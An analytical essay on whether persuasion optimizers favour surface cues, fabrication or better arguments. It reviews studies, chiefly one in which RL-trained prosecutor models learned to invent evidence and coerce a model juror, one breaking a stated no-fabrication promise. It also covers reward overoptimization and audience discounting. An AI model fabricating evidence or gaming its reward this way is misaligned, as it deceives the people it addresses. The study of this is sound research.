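Legitimate strategies could also raise the reward. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games played by untrained and differently instructed versions of the two models to find out which strategies were associated with larger belief shifts. They adjusted for how easy each case was, the model and its instructions. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and fabrication were among the strategies most strongly associated with larger shifts. Logical appeals and anchoring (giving the juror a reference point early on) were also associated with larger shifts.

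Wei and colleagues conclude that the reward lets an optimizer favour whichever effective strategies are easiest to discover. If so, that would directly support the claim that optimizers find shortcuts before better arguments. But this is an interpretation, because the experiment doesn't test how easy each strategy is to discover. The training curves cover only the 11 misaligned strategies, so they can't show whether fabrication rose before or after reasoning improved.

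There are other reasons why fabrication might grow while logic didn't. One is how often the models used each strategy to begin with. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, the push towards a strategy is proportional to

p × (1 − p) × d,

where p is the share of drafts that already use the strategy and d is how much it adds to the reward. The push is greatest when half the drafts use the strategy. If 95% of drafts already contain a logical appeal, the push is only about a fifth as strong as for an equally effective strategy that half of them contain. A prosecutor arguing from a list of evidence probably uses logic in most drafts, so there may have been little room for an increase.

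An improvement in logic could also have gone unnoticed, because the checking model recorded only whether a game contained a logical appeal, not whether the inference was sound. Confident tone is nearly as hard to detect in the results, because Wei and colleagues told the checking model not to count general statements of certainty, such as "the evidence is overwhelming", as misrepresentation. Belief coercion captures some overconfidence, but only when the prosecutor tells the juror what to conclude.

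The juror's instructions matter most. Wei and colleagues told the juror that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that any evidence it revealed was true, so a juror who hears of a written confession should become much more certain of guilt. The stubborn juror was also told to discount rhetoric and demand specific, corroborated proof. By the end of training, the smaller model responded to this demand by fabricating evidence in nearly every game, compared with 73% of games against a neutral juror.

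This helps explain why fabrication seemed so useful here but made no difference in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. Their participants had no assurance that a chatbot's claims were true, and telling it to fabricate changed few of its claims. An invented statistic about public spending is also much less decisive than an invented confession.

A model juror may reward different things from a human one. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between models' judgments of persuasive arguments and records of whether those arguments had changed people's minds. Models gave more weight to signs of credibility and to overlap with the topic, and less to novelty and emotion. The trained prosecutors supplied many signs of credibility. In a forgery case, for example, the larger model invented a forensic document examiner, bank records and a confession under oath.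 The title of a 2026 study by Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues, *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*, points to a related weakness in model receivers.

### What happened when misaligned strategies had a cost

Wei and colleagues also tried to stop the prosecutors from using misaligned strategies. Listing the permitted and forbidden strategies in the instructions reduced the number of misaligned strategies by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. Training on examples without misaligned strategies reduced it further. But once reinforcement learning began to reward belief shift alone, both models soon returned to the forbidden strategies.

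One prosecutor listed the rules in its private reasoning, promised to make no false claims, and then presented an invented letter as proof that the defendant had threatened the victim. The argument would have been poor even if the letter were real, because the quoted text threatened the defendant, and the prosecutor dated the letter two days before the assault but described the gap as a week.

A penalty in the reward worked better. Leaving out the formatting bonus, the reward became

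final belief − initial belief − 0.3 × number of misaligned strategies used.

With this reward, a misaligned strategy is worth using only if it raises the probability the juror assigns to guilt by more than 0.3. The table compares the results with those of training on belief shift alone. The comparison is rough, because the penalized runs lasted 200 steps instead of 100 and used the longer instructions.

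| Training | Belief shift, smaller model | Belief shift, larger model | Misaligned strategies, smaller model | Misaligned strategies, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief shift only | +76% | +132% | more than +25% | more than +25% |
| With penalty | +27.3% | +26.0% | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| With penalty, after learning from a stronger model | +31.0% | +48.5% | −72.1% | −60.5% |

In the last row, the models first imitated 614 games in which GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI, had used no misaligned strategies. In the theft case, the smaller model trained this way argued from the constable's discovery, the defendants' denials and the locked room, without a confession or a video. The juror's estimated probability of guilt reached 35% after the first message and 82% after the second.

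Penalized models improved much less, which Wei and colleagues take as a sign that the models explored few effective legitimate strategies. That would fit the claim that good arguments are harder to find. But the small models may have had no better arguments to find, because reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already writes at least occasionally.

The examples help to separate these explanations. In another run, the models imitated 614 of their own games that contained no misaligned strategies, and this gave them little advantage by the end of penalized training. The examples of honest prosecution had to come from a model that was better at it, which suggests that the small models lacked some of the necessary skill. The larger of the two benefited much more from the better model's examples, perhaps because it had more capacity to learn the skill, although two models are too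 few to establish a pattern.

If a lack of skill was the obstacle, the result is weaker evidence about the most capable models now in use. They can produce arguments that a model with 4 billion parameters can't, so an optimizer would have better drafts to reward. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model with 14 billion parameters, but that model is still small by current standards.

The evidence may also have limited how persuasive the honest prosecutors could be. A list of facts about a theft can justify only so much certainty, however well a prosecutor presents it. Near-certainty in almost every case may have been impossible without inventing facts. Consistent with this, the small models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini and then trained with the penalty balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, a more capable model. Neither OpenAI model had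 trained on these trials, though, so the comparison doesn't establish an upper limit.

### Fabrication as a general habit

Fabrication is hard to classify as either a surface cue or an argument. The confession invented for the theft case would have been useless in the forgery case, but the habit of inventing whatever proof is missing works in any case. To the juror, the result looks like a strong argument, and its only flaw is that the evidence doesn't exist.

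The increase in fabrication carried over to other subjects. Wei and colleagues trained the models only as prosecutors in criminal trials, then tested them as house sellers and nutritionists. In these roles, both models fabricated substantially more than before training, and the larger one fabricated more than twice as much.

The pooling argument can't explain why the prosecutors invented evidence instead of making better use of the real evidence. A model can practise both habits on every case, so the reactions to all 1,121 cases help it learn both. The prosecutors also didn't have to search for topic-specific facts, as they would in an argument about Mill Road, because each case came with its evidence. Invention had the advantage because it could supply exactly the proof the juror had asked for, which the real evidence often could not.

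A persuader can learn to respond to what a receiver lacks. Liu and colleagues trained one with a method that measures a simulated receiver's beliefs at every turn, and found that it learned to diagnose first and act afterwards. It also persuaded receivers it had not trained with. Working out what someone doubts is useful on any topic and is a large part of arguing well, but it can also help a persuader deceive, as when the prosecutor in the theft case identified a gap and filled it with a forgery.

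The models need not have intended to deceive anyone. Wei and colleagues took fabricated claims from different points in training and asked the models whether each was true. Claims from later in training were easier to recognize as false, but the trained models were worse at recognizing them, and worse still when asked in the middle of a trial. The researchers then trained the models to detect fabrications. They learned to do this almost perfectly, but while the reward stayed the same, the prosecutors used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

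Belief coercion is the closest thing in the experiment to a pure surface cue, because a prosecutor can end any message, whatever the case, by declaring that the probability of guilt is now above 90%. Belief coercion grew under the original reward, as expected from the cues-first argument, and the penalty reduced coercive strategies more than those that distort the facts. An extra sentence of pressure is easy to drop and may have added less to the reward than the 0.3 penalty took away. Fabrication may have added more, and it was penalized only once per game, however many claims the prosecutor invented.

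## Whether returns to surface cues run out

Wei and colleagues trained their prosecutors for 100 steps, and a longer run might have ended differently. A writer can remove only as many hedges as a message contains. If each increase in confidence or specificity helps less than the last, improving the argument should eventually help more, even for an optimizer that found the cues first.

### The switching condition

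Suppose an optimizer can spend its next unit of effort on either a surface cue or the argument. It does better to switch to the argument when

gain from the next unit of the cue < gain from the next unit of argument.

If further changes to a surface cue such as tone would add almost nothing, a modest improvement in the reasons is worth more, even if the cue has already added five points.

Gradient ascent adjusts every setting at once, so it shifts gradually from tone to arguments. The break-even rule b = a√K still gives the crossing point if *a* is the value of the next step in tone rather than the first. With 700 topics, separate arguments need to be worth 13 points each when the next step in tone is worth half a point, but only 2.6 points each when it is worth 0.1. If the model can improve its arguments through one shared habit, the crossing comes as soon as the next step in tone is worth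 less than the next step in the habit.

If the effects of tone and argument quality are additive and training continues until changing either one brings no further gain, the model ends up with both a confident tone and the best arguments it can make. In that case, finding the confident tone first doesn't change the final result.

Selection among drafts follows a different rule, which comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wrote it for a true reward plus random error, but the algebra is the same for an argument plus a cue. Let X be the points that a draft gains from its argument and Z the points it gains from cues, and suppose that the two are independent and normally distributed. When an optimizer picks the draft with the highest total, the argument's share of the gain is

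Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the drafts' arguments vary with a standard deviation of 2 points and their cues with a standard deviation of 1 point, arguments supply 80% of the gain. If the arguments' standard deviation is only half a point, they supply 20%. These shares are the same whether the optimizer chooses from 20 drafts or 2,000, so it does not use up one source of gain before turning to the other.

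If cues can add at most 3 points, a message that gains 10 points must get at least 7 from its argument. But the optimizer has to find such a message among its drafts. With standard deviations of 2 and 1, the best of 20 drafts gains only about 4 points on average, so the limit on cues would rarely matter.

### What one more claim is worth

Claim density is only partly a surface cue, but it is the feature for which experiments come closest to showing the shape of the curve. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI was 4.2 points more persuasive when it made about 37 claims per conversation than when it made about 12. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, every doubling adds the same amount:

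4.2 / log₂(37/12) ≈ 2.6 points.

Going from 12 claims to 24 adds about 0.2 points per added claim, while going from 37 to 74 adds about 0.07. A model that makes 12 claims needs about 4 more to gain one point, and a model that makes 37 needs about 11 more.

These figures may overstate the effect of each claim, because the messages in the condition with fewer claims were also shorter and slower, and length or speed may account for some of the persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less opportunity to think of counterarguments.

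Two conditions also can't show that the curve bends. A straight line between them gives 0.17 points per claim, however many claims there are. The case for a logarithm rests on its close fit across the study's 13 groups of conversations, and other comparisons give it mixed support:

- When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of combining the best model, prompt and training in 2025, the number of claims roughly quadrupled and persuasion rose by 6.5 points. That is a little over 3 points per doubling, although much else changed too.
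- Coaching led the elite debaters to make 54% more claims, which should have added about 1.6 points. The measured gain was 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5.
- The AI with 12 claims should have beaten the coached debaters by about 3.6 points, but they tied.

The curve is therefore a rough guide at best when the persuaders differ in more than their number of claims.

Even if the logarithm is right, an optimizer's returns on effort need not fall, because returns fall per claim but stay constant per doubling. A person who has to look up each fact spends effort on every claim. A language model that has learned to write replies twice as long may need only about the same adjustment to double them again, and would gain another 2.6 points each time until readers lost patience. Whether the optimizer ever reaches the switching condition therefore depends on how many claims a unit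 of effort adds, which these experiments did not measure.

### Where more specificity stopped helping

The same instruction can make one model more persuasive and another less persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) reused the fact-focused prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. In two experiments with 19,145 people, chatbots argued about a higher minimum wage or about in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each model in the second experiment raised the share of people on the side it argued for.

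| Model | Basic prompt | Fact-focused prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The standard errors are between 2 and 5 points, so most of these differences could be chance. The drop for GPT-5 is harder to attribute to chance, because GPT-4.1 also fell, from 17.1 to 12.7, in the first experiment, where the standard errors were only about 1 point.

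Facts may have crowded out a more effective strategy, calls to action. With the basic prompt, GPT-5 was unusually likely to suggest concrete actions, such as calling a state representative. Chen and colleagues had another model rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on ten strategies, and compared the ratings with attitude change on a five-point scale. Each extra point for calls to action was associated with 0.379 points more attitude change, the largest association of the ten. For sources, evidence and numbers, the figure was 0.007, indistinguishable from zero.

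The strategy that best predicted success here was a call to action, which is a surface cue because it gives no reason to support a policy and fits almost any topic. But a chatbot may be more likely to suggest an action, such as a phone call, to someone it has already persuaded, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading the associations as causal.

The experiments showed no sign that greater confidence had stopped making chatbots more persuasive. Each extra point for hedging and acknowledging trade-offs was associated with 0.117 points less attitude change, though this may be partly because chatbots hedge more with people who resist. The experiments did not vary how exact the figures were, so they can't show whether a needlessly precise number, such as the 640 metres of Mill Road, eventually puts readers off.

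Returns reversed more clearly in Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 experiment, where adding weak arguments for an exam made the students who would have to take it less persuaded. With such readers, an optimizer that kept adding weak arguments would score lower, so it would do better to look for stronger ones.

### Does a larger model persuade better?

Larger models generally reason better, so if better arguments add much persuasion once surface cues are exhausted, models should keep getting more persuasive as they grow. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* with 25,982 US adults. Most read one message of 150 to 250 words on one of ten political issues. Either a person or one of 24 language models wrote each message.

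The logarithmic curve that the researchers had planned to fit showed a gain of about 2.9 points in persuasiveness for each tenfold increase in model size. The best-fitting curve flattened faster, and implied that going from 300 billion parameters to 3 trillion would add less than one point.

The likely reason is that the largest models had already stopped making mistakes that have little to do with cues or clever reasoning. Small models sometimes wrote incoherent messages, strayed from the topic or argued for the wrong side, and adjusting for these failures weakened the link between size and persuasion. Message length, readability, and moral and emotional language did not significantly predict how persuasive a model was.

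The flattening is some evidence that better arguments don't persuade much more once a model has basic competence. But these models had no special training in persuasion, and 250 words leave little room for a careful argument. In conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. But among models that companies had trained heavily, the estimate was only 0.32 points and could have been zero.

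The single-message experiment also found its ceiling with an older generation of models, the best of which were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Chen and colleagues found that conversations with newer models moved opinion on the tuition policy by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. An earlier study in a similar setting used an older Claude model and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

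### When substance runs out before the cues

The best-known evidence on long optimization concerns quality in general. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and tracked what the large one thought of the results. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score, which counted as the true reward, rose and then fell. For selection among drafts, the true reward followed

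d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

d(α − β log d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized model's outputs have moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. With selection, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls as d increases further.

Selecting the best of 20 drafts gives d ≈ 1.4. Gao and colleagues selected from as many as 60,000 drafts, which gives d ≈ 3.2. The persuasion experiments that chose among 12 or 20 replies at each turn therefore applied fairly light optimization.

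More feedback pushes the limit back, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that the true gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from and K is now the KL divergence, not the number of topics. In their experiments, M ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the predicted dependence on M fitted well. That 500-fold increase raises √log M by only about 40%. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback also brings smaller gains each time. A persuasion score can therefore level off because the feedback has little more to teach, even if neither cues nor arguments have reached a ceiling.

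*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement as possible curves besides the rise and fall. If the true reward is argument quality, the diminishing-returns argument predicts that it will stay flat or fall at first, then rise once the cues stop raising the score. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured instead rise first and then fall.

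*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. A weaker judge model scored each answer against a list of criteria, and every 20 steps a stronger judge graded answers to a separate set of questions. In the main medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score rose to 72%. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

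Many of the criteria were general, such as being well organized. A model that starts every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy such a criterion on every question, and this pooling advantage should make the surface cue easy to find. Yet the answers got better before the model came to rely on shortcuts, as did those of Kenton and colleagues' mathematics solver.

The switching condition can explain this. An optimizer pursues either substance or surface cues, depending on which has the higher return at the time, so it can switch in either direction, and the returns to cues won't necessarily run out first. At the start, the model could still make many real improvements. As these became harder to find, exploiting the judge became the better way to raise its score. However, answering medical questions isn't persuasion, and a reward based on how much a reader's belief changes may favor substance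 less from the start.

Yang and colleagues also give a reason to think that the order of discovery can change the end point. Late in ordinary training, the model's answers became uniform and template-like. If every draft about Mill Road follows the same template, a better argument may never appear for the optimizer to reward. Scoring each answer on a random half of the criteria preserved more variety and reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4, but hardly changed the peak.

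### What may come instead of a better argument

When one cue starts to yield less, the optimizer's next-best option may be another cue. Suppose a cue can add at most one point to the score, and each step on it gains a tenth of what remains. Each step on the argument gains 0.05 points. An optimizer that always takes the best step will switch to the argument after seven steps on the cue. With ten such cues, it will switch after 70 steps, by which time the cues will have added about 5 points. A developer who stops that run after 50 steps will not see the switch.

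The optimizer may also turn next to inventing facts. There are only so many true, relevant facts about Mill Road, so an optimizer that makes up plausible false ones can keep adding apparent evidence after the true ones run out. The prosecutors' growing use of fabrication suggests this, although fabrication brought no measurable gain in Hackenburg and colleagues' limited test with human readers.

Developers often stop training early on purpose. Many add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which Gao and colleagues found affects the true reward much as ending training sooner does. Stopping early protects against the late decline that both Gao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues observed. If the optimizer found surface cues first, stopping early would also prevent it from switching to better arguments.

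A better argument can earn little when the receiver is already almost convinced. The trained prosecutors moved their juror to an average of 96% certainty, so even a perfect argument could add only 4 points on average. Evidence strong enough to multiply the odds of guilt by four earns a reward of 30 points when it takes a juror from 50% to 80%, but only 3 points when it takes a juror from 96% to 99%.

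People show a similar pattern. AI's lead over human persuaders was 3.7 points among participants who already leaned towards the proposal (the 75th percentile of initial agreement), compared with 8.7 at the 25th percentile. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that this may partly be because participants who already agreed had less room to change. Dalmiere and colleagues also found that the effects of training depended on readers' initial attitudes. An optimizer tested mainly on people who agree with it could appear to have run out of ways to become more persuasive.

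A score that stops rising is consistent with all of these possibilities. To tell them apart, researchers would have to save copies of the model throughout training and rate both the cues and the arguments each copy produces, judging the arguments by a standard that doesn't depend on whether they persuaded anyone.

| What happened | Surface cues | Argument quality | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
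| Switch to better arguments | Level off | Starts to rise as they do | Score keeps rising while accuracy holds up |
| Switch to another cue | One levels off, another rises | Flat | Removing the new cue cancels the later gain |
| Switch to invented facts | May level off | Flat once false claims are excluded | Accuracy falls |
| Training stopped too soon | Still rising at the end | Flat so far | A longer run shows a later switch |
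| Receiver almost convinced | Level off | Levels off too | Score rises again with a more sceptical receiver |

Researchers could also rewrite every draft in the same confident tone before scoring it, so that changes in tone could not raise the score even at the start of the run. If argument quality then rose sooner than in an ordinary run, the gains available from tone had been delaying it. If argument quality stayed flat, the model may have been unable to produce better arguments, or the receiver may not have rewarded them.

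## Whether audiences learn to discount surface cues

A writer who has removed every hedge can't sound more confident by that method, but readers may still respond to a confident tone as they always did, though their response can also change. Confidence persuades partly because people who sound sure have often turned out to know more than people who don't. If optimizers make every message sound sure, the tone stops being a sign of knowledge, and readers may learn to give it less weight. This audience adaptation would push an optimizer towards better arguments if readers learned quickly enough and discounted cues more than reasons.

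### How overuse makes a cue uninformative

Suppose half of all messages have strong arguments, and a confident tone appears in 80% of the strong messages and 30% of the weak ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a confident message is strong is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73.

Optimizers then add the tone to almost every message, so it appears in 95% of strong messages and 90% of weak ones. The same calculation now gives 0.51, barely better than chance.

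| | Before optimization | After optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages that sound confident | 55% | 92.5% |
| Probability that a confident message is strong | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Probability that a hesitant message is strong | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Messages misjudged by a reader who goes by tone alone | 25% | 47.5% |

If the effect of confidence has reached a ceiling, adding more doesn't make a message more persuasive, but the confidence it already has still helps. If audiences have adapted, they respond less to confidence at every level, so the same message persuades less than it did a year earlier. Researchers could tell the two apart by showing old messages to new readers.

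To put this in points, assume that readers move 10 points further for a message they are certain is strong than for one they are certain is weak, and that the movement is proportional when they are unsure. Sounding confident then moves readers 5.1 points further before optimization and 1.8 points further after they have adapted. If the half-point cue lost value in the same proportion, separate arguments on 700 topics would have to be worth about 5 points each, instead of 13, to compete with it.

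Optimizers gain most while readers still judge by the old pattern. Such readers would give the average message a 0.69 chance of being strong, although only half of messages are, and this error gains senders 1.9 points per message. Once readers adapt, their average estimate returns to 0.5 and the gain disappears. But a sender who then dropped the confident tone would lose 1.8 points, because hesitant messages are still more likely to be weak. Each sender can therefore still have a reason to use a cue after adaptation has cancelled the gain to senders as a group.

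The last row of the table is the best reason to expect pressure towards better arguments. A reader who went by tone used to misjudge one message in four and now misjudges nearly half, so readers have more to gain from examining the arguments. If they do examine them and can tell good ones from bad, an optimizer can persuade more readers by improving its arguments.

### A model of signals that senders can game

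In the model of Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, senders differ in two ways. Each has a natural level of some signal, η, which is what the receiver wants to know, and a gaming ability, γ. The receiver sees only the signal the sender chooses, x, and gives it a weight β when estimating η. Senders exaggerate more when the signal counts for more:

x = η + mβγ,

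where m is how easily senders can manipulate the signal. A high x may come from a high natural level or from skilful gaming, and the receiver can't tell which.

If natural level and gaming ability are unrelated, the weight that best fits the resulting data is, in Frankel and Kartik's formula,

best weight = 1 / (1 + k²β²),

where k is m multiplied by the spread of gaming ability and divided by the spread of natural levels. The receiver has no reason to change the weight once the one in use is also the one that fits best. This happens at 0.5 when k is 2 and at 0.2 when k is 10. At that point, the weight also equals the share of the variation in natural levels that the signal explains. Making the signal five times easier to game therefore reduces this share from 50% to 20%. It never reaches zero, so some incentive to game always remains.

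The receiver loses information here because some senders are better at gaming than others. If all of them exaggerated by the same amount, the receiver could subtract it. Campaigns that all used the same language model to add a cue might exaggerate equally, but the cue could still stop being informative because most cues have an upper limit. When all messages are as confident as they can be, as they nearly are in the example above, the receiver can't use confidence to tell them apart.

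In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) modelled online platforms that recommend whatever attracts engagement, and found that content with more gaming also tended to be of higher quality. They confirmed this pattern in Twitter data. Where it holds, a receiver who ignored the cue completely would lose useful information.

### Employers and cover letters

Employers discounted a cue in job applications after language models made it easy to produce. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send employers a price and a short written proposal. Before language models were widely used, a proposal one standard deviation more customized to the job improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, when most bids were between $30 and $250. Customization was useful to employers because it reflected effort,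 and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, customization no longer predicted completion, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply.

Workers used to have to read each job post to tailor an application letter to it. In April 2023, Freelancer.com added a button that used a language model to write a tailored letter for any job. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications in two job categories before and after the launch, and measured tailoring by how closely a letter's keywords matched the job post. Using the button raised tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations. After the launch, the link between tailoring and hearing back from the employer weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and getting the job disappeared.

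The result could have been similar even if no employer had changed how they judged letters. If employers wanted only a certain minimum of tailoring, the button would have pushed many letters past it, and further differences would have stopped mattering. Cui and colleagues tested this by comparing letters at the same level of tailoring before and after the launch. At every level, the advantage over the least tailored letters had shrunk, so employers were responding differently to equally tailored letters. But the comparison is between two periods, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the launch, so the button may not have caused all of the change.

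The change came within a month, although few employers on the site hire often enough to learn from their own mistakes. The Bayes example suggests that they could have adjusted this quickly by noticing that more messages sounded confident. A reader would need to find out how good about 22 confident messages turned out to be to learn that only 51% of them are now strong, down from 73%. But the reader needs to see only about seven messages, without checking how good any of them are, to notice that the share that sound confident has risen from 55% to 92.5%. If only half of all messages are strong and 92.5% sound confident, at most 54% of the confident ones can be strong.

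Employers were well placed to reason this way because they had about 51 applications to compare for the average job. Those who had hired on the site before, and so knew what applications used to look like, reduced the weight they gave to tailoring by 51%, compared with 28.5% for the others. A resident who gets a single message about Mill Road can't make these comparisons.

Employers appear to have turned to workers' reputation scores rather than to better-written letters. The link between a worker's score and hearing back from an employer grew 22% stronger. A reputation score on Freelancer.com is hard to fake because it depends on past jobs and reviews. A chatbot can claim to speak for road safety experts without any such record, so readers who give more weight to the source may just give an optimizer another cue to use.

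There is one hint that substance still mattered. Among letters written with the button, an extra 3.2 minutes of editing was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of getting the job. The average chance was 0.44%. The editing may have improved the letters, but workers may also have spent longer on letters for jobs that suited them.

### Readers and clickbait headlines

Clickbait headlines make people curious by leaving out what the story is about. The website Upworthy used them to reach up to 85 million people a month at its peak, according to *Who's Attracted to a Clickbait Headline?*, an article from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Its business then collapsed, but this may not show that readers had learned to ignore clickbait, because Facebook, which supplied much of the traffic, adapted first. According to *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019),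 Facebook measured how long people spent on each story and, from November 2013, gave less prominence to stories that readers quickly left. Their disappointment was measurable, but it had not stopped them from clicking.

In *The evolution of online news headlines*, Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) analysed about 40 million headlines from the past two decades. Many features that earlier research had linked to clickbait or more clicks became more common, including greater length, negative wording, pronouns and question words such as "why". The trend appeared in several countries and in high-quality and low-quality outlets.

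If readers had learned to ignore these features, outlets that track their clicks should have dropped them. But the Bayes example allows another explanation: the features no longer give any outlet an advantage, but an outlet that dropped them would fall behind. The headlines alone can't show which explanation is right, because they record what outlets published and not how readers responded. Experiments on readers that compare vague headlines with informative ones have reached conflicting results, as Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) note in *When curiosity gaps backfire*.

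Readers seem to tire of outlets that overuse clickbait. The Media Management and Transformation Centre's *Fascinating discovery* (2021) summarizes a study of more than 2 million social media posts, which estimated that outlets get the most clicks, likes and shares when clickbait makes up 21% of their posts on Facebook and 6% on Twitter. Outlets above those levels got less interaction.

Learning is easier here than in most persuasion because readers encounter the same outlet repeatedly and find out within seconds whether a story was worth the click. By contrast, someone who believes an invented figure about injuries on Station Road may never learn that it was false, and participants in the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues hardly noticed inaccurate claims.

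### What people do when they know the purpose

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, propose that people learn over time what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. A resident who realizes that the writer included the 640 metres of Mill Road to sound well informed may start to see the figure as a sign of salesmanship rather than knowledge. The figure would then count against the message instead of merely losing its value as a cue.

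Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the effect of giving people such knowledge directly. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for one side. The chatbot used the fact-focused prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. It was the same for everyone, and its server had no information about which notice each person had seen.

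One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card stating that the messages were AI-generated, then a banner stating the same throughout the conversation. The third group's card also stated which position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and explained that it had been told not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. Everyone who got a card had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds.

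Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no notice and by 13.1 points with the AI label. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. With the fuller notice, support rose by 6.3 points, an estimated 6.8 points less than with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The fuller notice appeared to reduce persuasion on all 60 issues.

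The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Between 98% and 99% of people in every group said so afterwards, and almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the chatbot's polished, information-rich style revealed that it was an AI, though its immediate replies may have been enough. People recognized the AI but did not discount what it wrote. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say AI persuasion could become less effective as people come to dismiss arguments they recognize as AI-generated, but they consider the evidence for this weak so far.

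The experiment shows that people can discount a persuasive message when someone tells them its purpose and method, but not that they would work this out for themselves. Participants who saw no notice could see the whole conversation, yet their views moved twice as far as those of participants who saw one. The notice combined several pieces of information, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that its effect may fade as people get used to such notices.

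### When distrust falls on good arguments too

A drop in persuasion doesn't by itself shift an optimizer toward better arguments. Suppose distrust halves the effect of everything a chatbot writes. A cue that was worth *a* points is now worth *a*/2, and a habit of arguing well that was worth *B* points is now worth *B*/2. The break-even rules, *B* = *a* for the habit and *b* = *a*√*K* for separate arguments, stay the same. The optimizer's score falls, but its best next step changes only if the receiver discounts cues more than reasons.

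Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not vary the quality of the chatbot's arguments, so their results can't show whether the notice made people selective. Some signs suggest that it did more than make them dismissive. People who had seen the fuller notice reported looking for flaws and thinking of contrary information more than the others did, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice. If the elaboration likelihood model is right, careful readers should be harder to impress with weak arguments. But people who look for flaws may not find them, and the students who read flawed arguments for the university exam rarely mentioned the flaws.

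The cover letters show indiscriminate distrust more clearly. The link between tailoring and hearing back from employers weakened by 70% for letters written with the AI button and by 36% for letters written without it. Employers may have recognized some of the AI-written letters, which would explain the difference. But workers who tailored their letters by hand also lost some of the benefit, unless they had all used another AI tool. To estimate the harm such a loss could do, Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written proposals carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

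Something similar could happen to the better-reasoned message about Mill Road. If residents come to assume that any figure in a chatbot's message may be invented, a true comparison with Station Road will be much less persuasive, as will false ones. Stafford may be right that people would come to distrust models that kept misleading them, but the optimizer would gain from honesty only if residents could tell which models had done so. That is possible when a message comes from a known source with a record they can check, but not when it is anonymous.

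### Which side learns faster

Audiences also take time to adapt, and an optimizer can use that time. Employers responded to AI-written letters within a month, which is fast for people, but a developer can collect thousands of conversations and retrain a model in less time than that. If the optimizer moves to a new cue whenever readers start to discount the old one, it can always be using a cue that still works. Pooling makes this more likely, because a new cue that works on every topic shows up quickly in the data.

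The optimizer has to keep collecting reactions to track changes in what persuades readers. A reward model trained on last year's conversations will keep scoring a confident tone highly after readers have stopped responding to it, and the messages it selects will become more overconfident while persuading fewer people. The reward model is also an audience for these messages, but it learns to discount a cue only when developers retrain it on new judgements.

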